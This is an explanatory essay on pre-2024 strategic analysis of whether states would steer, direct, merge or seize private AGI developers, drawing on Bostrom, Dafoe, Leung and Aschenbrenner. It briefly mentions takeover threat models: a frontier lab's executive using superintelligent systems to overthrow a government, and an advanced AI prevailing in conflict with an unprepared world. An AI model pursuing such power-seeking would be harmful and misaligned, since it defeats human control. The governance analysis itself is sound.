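# State takeover of private AGI developers in strategic analysis before 2024

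## What it would mean for a state to take over an AGI developer

A state takes over a developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it seizes the company, merges it with others, or directs its work by binding orders. AGI means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody had built such a system before 2024, but the best-known attempts were by private companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone forecasting how AGI would arrive had to decide whether those companies would still control its development by then.

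Leung (2019), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, writes that global corporations with commercial aims now drive strategic technology and that private capital increasingly pays for frontier research, in contrast to the earlier era of government laboratories and defence-funded research groups. A government that wanted AGI for itself would probably have to get it from a private company. It could do so in several ways, which would leave quite different people in charge.

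### AGI, takeoff and the prize for coming first

The term AGI has never had a settled definition. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described general intelligence as, roughly, the ability to achieve goals efficiently in many different fields. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared rival definitions before proposing levels of AGI, which grade a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. The lack of an agreed definition probably matters less for forecasts about governments than one might fear, because officials will react to what they think a system can do for armies and economies, whether or not it meets anyone's definition.

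Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised much of this vocabulary, called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Many later writers use the words more loosely and call a takeoff of a few years slow. The speed greatly affects what a state can do, since a takeoff lasting a few hours would be over before a legislature could pass a law.

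Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Software might confer one because AI research is itself intellectual work. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes early versions of a superintelligent machine quickly building more advanced ones. The leader might then pull away from its rivals before they could catch up.

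Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book debated how large a lead a private company would need to dominate the world, under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought it much more likely that somebody would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with taking everyone else's. He allowed an exception for a sudden jump that nobody had anticipated, which might take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. The case for a private company dominating the world therefore depends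 heavily on speed and surprise.

Analysts spoke of a race because they thought the prize might go to whoever came first. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, defines a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a race has a clear goal state, which is why there is no GDP race, and that losing is much less frightening if AI gives the winner no decisive strategic advantage. The worry about racing is mostly about safety. Bostrom and colleagues write that developers who fear coming second may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for controls to be installed and tested, and avoid control methods that use computing power or reduce performance.

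### Steering, direction, merger and seizure

Governments influence companies all the time, and most of that influence falls well short of takeover. *Steering* covers contracts, subsidies, minority stakes, export controls and general rules, as long as the firm keeps the main decisions. The three forms of takeover are these:

- *Direction*: the owners stay, but binding orders decide what the firm builds, for whom, and who may see it.
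- *Merger by the state*: the state causes several developers to combine into one project, whoever owns it.
- *Seizure*: the state takes ownership or physical control of a developer or its assets. Nationalization is the lasting form.

The example of Merrow, an invented American company some months away from finishing a very capable model, shows what each would change. The table lists who makes the final decision on when the model is released, who works on it, what stays secret, and how fast the work goes.

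| Merrow's position | Release | Staff | Secrecy | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sale**: an agency buys the standard product | Merrow | Merrow | Merrow | Merrow |
| **Steering**: the agency pays for a special version, the state buys a tenth of the shares, export rules close some markets | Merrow, outside the closed markets | Merrow, though the agency vets people who work on its version | Merrow, except for the agency's version | Merrow, with an eye on the next contract |
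| **Direction**: binding orders, same owners | Government | Merrow hires; officials decide who gets a clearance | Government | Government sets priorities and deadlines; Merrow's managers run the work |
| **Merger**: Merrow and two rivals become one project | The project's board, or the officials above it | The project, which picks from all three firms | Government, in most versions | The board |
| **Seizure**: the state owns Merrow | Government | Government appoints the managers; engineers can still resign | Government | Government, through the budget |

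Real cases will not fit neatly into these rows. Even the top row is a little artificial, because a large firm with defence customers starts some way down the table. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, complains that Bostrom wrote as if technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security apparatus.

The hardest distinction to draw is between steering and direction. A reasonable test is whether Merrow can refuse and carry on with its business. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, describes several series of policy levers that move from steering to direction in small steps. In the series on development, the government first requires reports on large training runs (the long computations that produce a model), then requires its approval before a run begins, then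 licenses developers, and in the extreme case bans the work. Required reporting is still steering, but approval that officials can withhold run by run is direction, even if the statute behind it looks like an ordinary regulation. The post uses "soft nationalization" to mean the growth of state control through many such levers without a change of owner, so the term covers some steering and some direction.

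Officials can also direct a firm without written orders. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which officials approach a developer with a request that is "nothing official", while hinting at the commotion that would follow if Congress or the President got involved. If Merrow's managers obey because they expect worse otherwise, officials are directing the firm, though an outsider couldn't tell this from the statutes.

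Something close to direction has since happened publicly. In 2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to a model called Fable 5, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The government took no shares in the company. The essay treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum and focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who may release it, who controls access to it and who has the final say. Those are better questions than who owns the company, though ownership still determines who gets the profits and who can sell the company.

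The line between steering and seizure, near the bottom of the table, is also blurred. *Soft Nationalization* includes forced appointments to a company's board, from a single seat to full control, and cites the US government's handling of the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Appointing one director to Merrow's board would be steering, but appointing the entire board would effectively be seizure, even if private shareholders kept their shares.

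Unlike the other forms of takeover, a merger changes the number of projects and may leave ownership unchanged. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the leading American companies "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) under US government leadership. The founding documents would determine who makes decisions after a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Without a similar arrangement, Merrow's former managers, those of its two rivals and several government departments would all have some claim to decide how fast development proceeds.

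### Takeover as a variable

A forecaster can assume that AGI developers will stay private or that the state will own them, or can treat takeover as a variable and estimate how probable it is, when it would come relative to AGI, what form it would take, and how rivals would respond. Dafoe treated it as a variable in 2018. He asked how likely governments were to treat AI research as a matter of national security at or before the point of transformative capabilities, under what circumstances they might do so, and what legal tools they could use to control companies. In his section on races, he asked what difference it makes if the leading team is a state or has a state's close support.

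These estimates depend on one another. A government that seizes a developer two years before AGI has time to replace managers and build secure facilities, whereas one that does so a week after a fast takeoff has begun may achieve nothing. In the exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), complete nationalization tended to be harder and less common in the United States than in China, and when American players tried it, they typically did so late in the game, often through some public-private partnership. These results are stronger evidence of what informed people find plausible than of what a cabinet would do.

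This can make a large difference, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose five firms are working towards AGI. Three are American and will finish in 12, 14 and 16 months, and two are Chinese and will finish in 19 and 21. Proper safety testing takes six months, and every firm would rather skip it than lose.

If all five firms stay private, the leader can test for only two months before the second American firm catches up, so the first AGI will probably arrive without proper testing. If each government instead merges its own firms, and each merged project is as far along as its best member, there are only two competitors, at 12 and 19 months. The American project can then test for the full six months and still finish first, at 18 months.

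The favorable result depends on which countries the rivals are in. If the firms at 14 and 19 months trade places, so that the closest competitor is Chinese, the same two mergers leave the gap at two months. The American project still has no time to test, and its competitor is now a government with an army. The result also depends on how China responds. If, in the original line-up, the American merger alarms China into pooling its engineers and chips, and this saves four months, China finishes at 15 months and the American lead shrinks from seven months to three.

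An analyst who gives the mergers a 40% chance of happening in time, and thinks there is a 50% chance that China would speed up in this way, should put the chance of a full safety test at 20% in the original line-up. An analyst who assumes the firms stay private throughout would say 0%, and one who assumes takeover but forgets China's response would say 100%. None of these numbers should be taken seriously, but the analysts agree about the technology, and their estimates differ only because they treat takeover differently.

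### Who was asking

Much of the pre-2024 thinking on this question came from a few places. The most important were Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, and its governance group under Allan Dafoe. MIRI wrote mainly about the technical danger, but its ideas about takeoff shaped what others expected of politics. Washington think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security wrote about AI and international security, and Dafoe's agenda lists their work under near-term challenges such as autonomous weapons and cyber-operations. People also argued a good deal on online forums, in comments like Christiano's.

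These authors were closely connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Bostrom, Leung, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Dafoe was also one of the two examiners of Leung's thesis.

The main dates are as follows.

- **2008**: Yudkowsky published an essay on AI as a factor in global risk, in a volume that Bostrom co-edited.
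- **2013**: Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote a mathematical model of a race to build AI.
- **2014**: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raised the possibility that a state would promptly nationalize a project that showed enough progress.
- **2017**: The Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into its operations, and China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.
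- **2018**: Dafoe published his research agenda in August, the month in which President Trump approved a defence act that created a national security commission on AI.
- **2019**: Leung submitted her thesis.
- **2022**: The Biden administration began enforcing export controls to keep the most advanced chips from China.
- **2023**: President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.

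Writers in this period held four main views about what governments would do. Bostrom gave the best-known version of the view that a state that saw AGI coming would seize it. Leung predicted that the state would increase its control over private firms through law, defence demands and export controls, without owning them. Others thought governments would be unwilling or unable to take over AGI developers. And some held that China had no need to take over its AI firms because the party-state, the system in which Communist Party and government bodies rule together, already controlled them.

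## The view that a state which sees AGI coming will seize it

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* starts from what officials know. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He supposed this was because almost everyone thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, was a remote prospect. The passage, which Carrigan reproduces, then describes what might happen if that changed:

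1. Prestigious scientists commonly come to believe that there is a substantial chance of superintelligence arriving soon.
2. The major intelligence agencies probably start monitoring the groups and individuals who seem to be doing relevant research.
3. A government that sees enough progress in a project can take it over. Bostrom's phrase is "promptly nationalized".
4. If political elites also come to take the danger seriously, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

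The whole sequence depends on the authorities foreseeing an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up sharply. Bostrom left open whether they would, and he hedged every step. The steps explain only how a government would get the chance to seize a project. Its motive is the decisive strategic advantage that the first superintelligence might bring.

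Bostrom did not specify how many scientists must be convinced or how much progress is enough, which makes the prediction hard to refute. If a government leaves its leading developers in private hands, a defender of the view can always reply that officials do not yet believe superintelligence is close.

### What a government would have to watch

A state needs much less surveillance to seize the leading project than to ban everyone else's work. Bostrom thought an agency might only need to watch the several best-resourced projects to keep track of the leader. It would have to look much more widely to prevent any work outside authorised institutions, because many small projects and individuals can make at least some progress.

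Bostrom wrote that a project is easier to spot if it needs expensive equipment, as whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running a copy of it as software) would. AI research, he wrote, required only a personal computer, and people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. He still thought it would not be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI, so an agency could watch them even if it couldn't find their computers.

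The claim about personal computers now looks wrong, at least for the leading projects. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected developers to train models by 2027 or 2028 on clusters (large groups of chips working together) that cost more than $100 billion, and thought the cost would leave two or three leading players. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, also writes that frontier companies need hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can spend that much without suppliers, investors and electricity companies finding out, so an agency that wants to monitor the leaders can start with a short list of companies. Monitoring everyone else is still hard, because a small group can find a better algorithm without owning a cluster.

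Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that two kinds of openness have opposite effects on the likelihood of nationalization. If developers are open about what their systems can do, nationalization becomes more likely, because a government can see exactly when and where to intervene. If they publish their science and code, it may become less likely, because capable projects would then exist in many places, including abroad, and any one company would have less proprietary material worth taking. Bostrom added that openness might foster a culture among researchers that is hostile to government control.

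The paper also contains a small model of who is likely to reach AI first. Suppose building it takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years then has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding each idea, and *p* to the power *k* of finding them all. For a team of *n* people who share everything, the probability for each idea rises to *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*) to the power *k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

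If each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of 0.05 per year, then over five years a lone researcher has a 22% chance of finding it and a team of ten has a 92% chance. If AI requires only one idea, the team is about four times as likely to succeed. If it requires three, the team's chance is about 77% and the lone researcher's is about 1%, so the team is roughly seventy times as likely to succeed.

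Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows why secrecy might help a state that wants to seize the winner. When developers keep their ideas secret, the winner will probably be a large organisation that an agency would already be watching. When everyone publishes and only one insight is missing, a small group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size, and the agency may never have heard of it. According to Aschenbrenner, companies had stopped publishing their key algorithmic secrets by 2024. This secrecy and the cost of clusters have made the leading projects much easier to identify than Bostrom assumed in 2014, though the secrecy may also have made their progress harder to judge from outside.

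### State projects and confiscation in other early writing

Several writers gave the state a different role before Bostrom's book appeared. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed proposals in which the state would slow the field by regulation, because an intelligence explosion might move too fast for people to deliberate about it or supervise it.

The philosopher David Chalmers put a related question to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. In a 2010 footnote, quoted in Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he reports the consensus that the US military would not try to prevent the creation of AI, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. A conversation at one academy is thin evidence about what a government would do. The reasoning still matters for takeover because it rules out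 the most obvious alternative, which is for a government that fears both the technology and its rivals to simply shut down its own developers.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described a state starting its own project, an "AI Manhattan Project". They were worried about a lead in AI research. If AI made research fifty times faster, to take an illustrative number, a rival six months behind would face the equivalent of 25 years of progress before its own intelligence explosion began. A gap of that size might let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed states. They did not think automated weapons would provoke such a project, because a country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

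They argue that a state would launch such a project because it distrusted its rivals with that much power or wanted the power for itself. It would also have strong incentives "to ensure government control" over any system capable of producing an intelligence explosion. That phrase would cover private systems as well as public ones, but the competitors in their abstract are states. In a comment underneath, a reader asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration.

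Tomasik, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, came closest to Bostrom's view. He thought the US military would at some point "confiscate the project from Google or Facebook", unless it was already secretly ahead of them. He expected the military to act on a threat to national security that it would have to be very naive to overlook. He pointed to the US government's record in large technical projects, and quoted Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, as expecting governments to bring more resources than any private company once they got serious.

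Tomasik also listed three ways a private project might escape seizure. AI might improve so suddenly that nobody saw it coming, the developers might stay hidden long enough, or they might move to a country where the government could not reach them. He doubted that other countries would tolerate such a haven. He concluded that governments would ultimately control AI development, or "at least partner closely with Google", which is a softer claim than the word "confiscate" suggests.

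The distinction between a state project and a seized company does not matter for some purposes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, modelled a race between "development teams", which could be companies or ministries. But the distinction matters a great deal for forecasting who will build AGI. A government that starts from scratch has to hire people who mostly work elsewhere. By the 2020s, a government that wanted to be first would have had much more to gain from taking control of a company that was already ahead.

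### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, revived the view in 2024 and stated it more forcefully than anyone else has. In Situational Awareness, he argues that superintelligence would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that democratic governments do not leave such weapons with companies. He notes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess an assembled one.

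He thinks a chief executive in sole command of superintelligent systems could plausibly overthrow the government. The executive would not need the cooperation of the company's employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. He also doubts that any private company could protect its models against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. That would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres. He believes the need for security alone might bring about a government project.

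The case is strongest when combined with what Shulman and Armstrong wrote about rivals. If a government believes that a company on its territory will soon have the means to overthrow it or to disarm its enemies, it has three options. Leaving the company alone means relying on the good character of a few executives and on the company's security. Stopping the work may hand the lead to a foreign power. Taking over the company is also risky, but it is the only option that gives the government control of the weapon. This argument holds even if officials are neither far-sighted nor well-meaning.

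Aschenbrenner's triggers resemble Bostrom's but are more public and dramatic. In his scenario, scientists, executives and officials gradually reach a consensus. A frightening demonstration follows, perhaps of an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories may cause an uproar in Congress. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. As of October 2026, that period has barely begun, so the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted.

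Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the pandemic. In February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. This is decent evidence that Washington can act very suddenly once a threat is close, but weaker evidence for takeover, since most of the emergency money supported businesses that stayed in private hands. Aschenbrenner also reports that most of his friends in San Francisco find a government project obvious once they consider it. They know the technology well, but they wouldn't make the decision.

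### Testing the links

The view applies only if officials see AGI coming. In Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano thought that an advanced AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he said he would be quite surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. Aschenbrenner is less optimistic and expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as it was at first with the atomic bomb. He leaves open whether it will realize what is happening two years before an intelligence explosion or in the middle of one.

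The speed of takeoff poses a harder problem for this view. A very fast takeoff gives a government the strongest reason to seize the leading company but the least time to do it. In a slow takeoff, officials have years to organise, but they gain less by seizing any one company because rivals stay close behind the leader and older weapons still deter. Seizure therefore seems most likely if officials expect a fast takeoff well before it begins, which requires them to act on a contested forecast.

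A government that sees AGI coming may not need to own the companies developing it. Bostrom pointed out in 2025 that privately owned companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman develop most of America's advanced weapons. The government is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, restricts what they may tell foreigners, places its own staff in their facilities and can have its orders filled first. The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 also required no change of owner. It is plausible that a state will insist on controlling a decisive weapon, but much less plausible that it will insist on owning the company that develops it.

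Aschenbrenner accepts most of this. He says his project need not look like "literal nationalization", and suggests a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. He notes that such an arrangement would be more private than any previous development of weapons of mass destruction. His argument supports direction or merger better than seizure.

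AGI companies might have less political protection than arms manufacturers. Bostrom observes that defence contractors shield themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. An AGI company would probably employ few people relative to its value, and the public might blame it for destroying jobs elsewhere. If it also made enormous profits, it would be a tempting target. Warnings about Chinese competition might stop the government from shutting it down, but they would do little to protect its independence and could just as easily be used to argue for taking it over.

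The word "promptly" is probably the weakest part of Bostrom's original sequence. A government can quickly surround a building, but a frontier AI project depends on engineers who can resign and data centres that may be in other countries. Aschenbrenner, who wants state involvement, says the government would "dearly need" a couple of years to tighten security, brief officials and build a working merged laboratory.

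As of June 2025, Bostrom could find no national government publicly known to be running a frontier AGI project. This is only weak evidence against the view, because it mainly depends on the authorities believing that superintelligence is close, and arguably they did not yet believe this. It does show that the possibility of AGI, which scientists had discussed openly for years, was not enough to prompt a takeover.

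### From forecast to policy dispute

After Aschenbrenner's essay, the discussion shifted from what governments would do to what they should do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before he brought the idea to a wider public. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission then formally recommended one. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on a year of investigation and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals, about how such a project might succeed or fail. It concludes that setting one up and securing it would not be easy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also treats government control as a scenario to plan for. By 2025, some people were working on the practical details of a takeover,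 though this doesn't show that one is coming.

In 2025 Bostrom, by contrast, argued for resisting nationalization. In 2017 he had been unsure whether government control of advanced AI would be good, and thought the answer might depend on who would control it otherwise. Under his 2025 model of "open global investment", one or more companies would develop AGI within rules set by a government, and investors from around the world, including rival states, could buy shares. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

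Part of Bostrom's argument is about fairness, since an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares such a project with private companies using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same share, to 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is slightly less unequal. The comparison assumes that people would own AGI companies about as widely as they own shares in general. Bostrom notes that small groups hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, so control of AGI could easily be no more equal under private ownership.

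The other part concerns incentives. Wealthy and powerful people who own shares in an AGI company have a personal reason to oppose its expropriation, and a foreign government that stands to profit from the company has somewhat less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom claims that this might reduce the urgency or scale of rival efforts, which seems about right, but he does not expect it to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

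Much depends on whether anyone would believe the host government's promise. Bostrom suggests writing it into laws and treaties, keeping some data centres and models abroad, and even giving foreign countries a shared off-switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries withholding their messages to stop the data centres.

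These measures would probably work best against a government that was only mildly tempted to seize the company. Officials who saw AGI as a decisive weapon would have the strongest motive to break their promise, and a proposed foreign off-switch might well prompt them to seize the company before anyone could install it.

Bostrom's model also allows considerable state control. He writes that if competition between developers proved too dangerous, the government could license only one company or force the others to merge with it, perhaps in a public-private partnership. Investors would keep their shares, but the state would decide who could build AGI.

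## The view that the state will steer private firms without owning them

Governments may never have to make the promise Bostrom asked of them in 2025, because they may never want to own an AI company. Leung forecast that the American state would gain control over AI firms while leaving them in private hands. Her forecast concerns AI in general rather than AGI. She based it on the politics of earlier American technologies and was arguing against a common view that AI companies had become too big to regulate.

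### How firms gain the lead and the state returns

Leung calls AI a strategic general purpose technology, meaning a widely usable technology that could bring vast economic value and substantially affect national security. In her model, three actors shape such a technology. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. The third group, researchers at universities and non-profit institutions, wants to pursue research for some mixture of prestige, money and curiosity.

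These goals stay the same throughout, but each actor's position changes on research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern. Each of these four factors can be a resource that an actor uses to get its way, or a constraint. The table shows what happens as the technology matures.

| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research funding** | A shrinking resource | A growing resource | A constant constraint, because the money comes with conditions |
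| **Ability to innovate** | A shrinking resource | A growing resource | A shrinking resource |
| **Law** | A growing resource | A tightening constraint | A tightening constraint |
| **Public concern** | A tightening constraint | A tightening constraint | A constant resource |

The technology passes through three phases:

1. *Emergence and promise*. The state pays for most of the research, because private investors find the returns too uncertain. Universities and government laboratories do the work.
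2. *Commercialisation and proliferation*. Investors arrive once they can see a profit. Firms build up money, equipment and skilled staff, and the technology spreads abroad. The state becomes mainly a customer for products that grew out of research it once funded.
3. *Consolidation and contestation*. A few firms dominate the market and their conflicts with the state intensify, typically after a sudden event such as a well-publicised failure or misuse of the technology.

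By the last phase the state has lost its lead in money and skill, but it is still the only actor that can change the law. Leung thinks that rivalry with another country, or public worry about the technology, will give it a reason to do so. For example, a firm wants to sell its products everywhere, while a government that fears a rival wants to keep them at home. The government can pass an export law to do this, though the firm can lobby against it.

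AI had followed this path fairly closely by 2019, when Leung placed it in the commercial phase. The American government had paid for much of the early research, largely through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By 2017 Amazon was spending $16.1 billion a year on research and development and Alphabet $13.9 billion, while the federal budget for 2019 set aside $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the company figures cover all their research and the federal figure covers only part of the government's. Still, venture capital investment in AI companies had grown almost fivefold between 2013 and 2017, and the government had never built a comparable ability to develop AI itself.

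There were also early signs that the state was getting involved again. Congress had hardly discussed AI before 2016, but its members introduced six bills on it in 2017 and 2018. The Pentagon had opened an office in Silicon Valley to find useful commercial technology. The committee that reviews foreign investment had blocked several Chinese attempts to buy into American technology companies before a law reformed it in August 2018.

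The historical support for the model is weaker than it first appears. Leung built it from existing scholarship and "general intuition", then used case studies of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography both to check and refine it, so it naturally fits them quite well. All three cases are American, and none involves nuclear technology, the most obvious precedent for a takeover.

She also concluded from the cases that a government keeps more control over an industry that depends on its orders. This should lower confidence in the forecast a little, because the leading AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public. A government that is a minor customer can't get its way by threatening to buy elsewhere, so it has to rely on the law.

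### Three predictions for AI

Leung's main answer to Dafoe's question about legal tools was export controls. She expected the United States to use them to keep AI products, knowledge and talent from China. The Commerce Department had announced in November 2018 that it planned to revise its export rules to cover "emerging technologies", and AI was the longest section in its list of these technologies.

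She did not expect the controls to work well on software. Export rules had failed to stop cryptography from spreading, and she saw little reason why AI programs would be easier to contain. The rules would also reduce companies' foreign sales and anger researchers who were used to working across borders. Her prediction that officials would use export controls should therefore be scored separately from her prediction that the controls would have limited effect on software.

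Her second prediction was that the industry would split into firms willing to work for the military and firms that refused. The best-known evidence at the time suggested that firms would generally refuse. In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was a contractor on Project Maven, the Pentagon's machine-learning effort, whose first tasks included automating the analysis of drone footage. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned.

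Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. Several days later it published AI principles that included a commitment not to pursue AI weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, citing those principles, though its chief executive also said that parts of the work fell outside the company's government certifications.

Leung pointed out that the Pentagon had lost Google as a supplier but kept Project Maven, so the protest had not given engineers a veto over military AI. Anduril, a young defence company, began working on Maven, plausibly in Google's place. Booz Allen Hamilton won an $886 million contract to provide machine-learning support to the government, and BAE Systems and Raytheon took on similar work. Companies that the public rarely notices have much less to fear from protests, so Leung expected them to supply the military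 even if a few famous firms would not.

Third, Leung predicted that researchers would lose influence. Their scarce skills gave them bargaining power in 2018, but more people were training in the field and firms controlled a growing share of the money. Leung also expected national security laws to restrict researchers directly, perhaps through visa rules or reviews of papers before publication. She thought Maven might be an anomaly. Amazon's employees had asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the government for immigration enforcement, but it kept selling to government customers. Microsoft's employees objected without success to its work for the immigration authorities and to its bid for the cloud contract that Google had abandoned.

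The model behind this prediction covers researchers at universities and non-profits, whereas the people who protested against Maven worked for Google. A professor probably loses influence when the money moves to industry, but an engineer who moves with it may well gain some, at least while the company finds it hard to replace her. The failed protests at Amazon and Microsoft are therefore better evidence for the prediction than the model is.

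Leung acknowledged that a forecast extrapolated from common patterns leaves no room for exceptional events, and she named several that could upset hers. Tension between the United States and China might let the state marshal industry "in a far more coordinated and successful manner than predicted". A single company might become unprecedentedly powerful through sufficiently advanced AI, or researchers might become an organised political force. AGI would make at least the first two much more likely, so her forecast is probably a better guide to the years before AGI than to its arrival.

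### What makes a technology strategic

Leung takes it as given that states care about certain technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, try to explain when a state should give a technology its highest attention. They offer a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is the technology's economic or military usefulness. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. For instance, a company that does basic research creates benefits for others that it cannot charge for, so it will do less research than would be best for the country. *Nationalization* here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership. A medical discovery that soon benefits every country would score low on this measure.

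Because the formula multiplies its three terms, a technology that scores close to zero on any of them is not strategic. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1. With made-up scores, chipmaking machines might get 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality and 0.8 for nationalization, for a product of 0.58. An infantry machine gun might get 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, for a product of 0.07. The gun is vital to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so the government has no special problem to solve.

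Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already take all their effects into account. By the same reasoning, a government that seizes an AI company might make it less strategic, in their sense, because the government would then bear the costs and benefits that the private owners had ignored. Subsidies, shared technical standards and export rules can also ensure that these effects are taken into account, and the formula does not rank these options or ownership above one another.

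They describe three common sources of externalities:

- *Cumulative*: early leaders are hard to catch, as with aircraft engines.
- *Infrastructure*: the benefits spread widely through the economy or the armed forces, as they did with railways.
- *Dependency*: a foreign power could cut off the supply. Germany discovered this in the First World War, when the British blockade stopped its imports of Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives.

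A policy that addresses one strategic problem can make another worse. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe were writing, so Washington could hold back China's chip industry by restricting sales. But those sales also help pay for the research that keeps American firms ahead. Suppose an American firm sells $10 billion of equipment a year, including $3 billion to China, and spends 15% of its sales on research. A complete ban on sales to China would cut its annual research budget by $450 million. If a Japanese competitor that spends the same share on research picked up all of those sales, its budget would grow by $450 million, and the American firm's would fall by $900 million relative to it. Nationalizing the American firm would not solve this problem, since a state-owned firm would lose the same customers.

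Ding and Dafoe think that infrastructure matters most for AI. They expect AI to resemble electricity, which transformed industry only after many complementary inventions, and they write that its spread could take decades. Whether AI resembles electricity is probably the deepest disagreement between people who expect the state to steer developers and people who expect it to seize them. If it does, a country gains from AI when thousands of firms learn to use it, and a government that seized the leading developer would get little. If AI is more like a decisive weapon, who possesses it matters much more than how widely businesses have adopted it.

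Ding and Dafoe expect the military advantage of coming first to vary by application. They think a lead would be hard to keep in image recognition for reconnaissance, which builds on open civilian research, and easier to keep in complex weapons that include some autonomy. Neither example involves an AI system that speeds up AI research, which is what gave Bostrom's leader its decisive advantage. The comparison with electricity therefore offers little reassurance to readers who think such a system is likely.

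The history of American technology policy gives more reason to doubt a swift takeover, since it suggests that officials can agree for years that a technology is vital without doing much about it. Between 1987 and 1991, official and expert bodies produced at least six reports on which technologies were critical to the country. One panel gave no criteria and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry. Later researchers found that the reports had little formal effect on federal policy.

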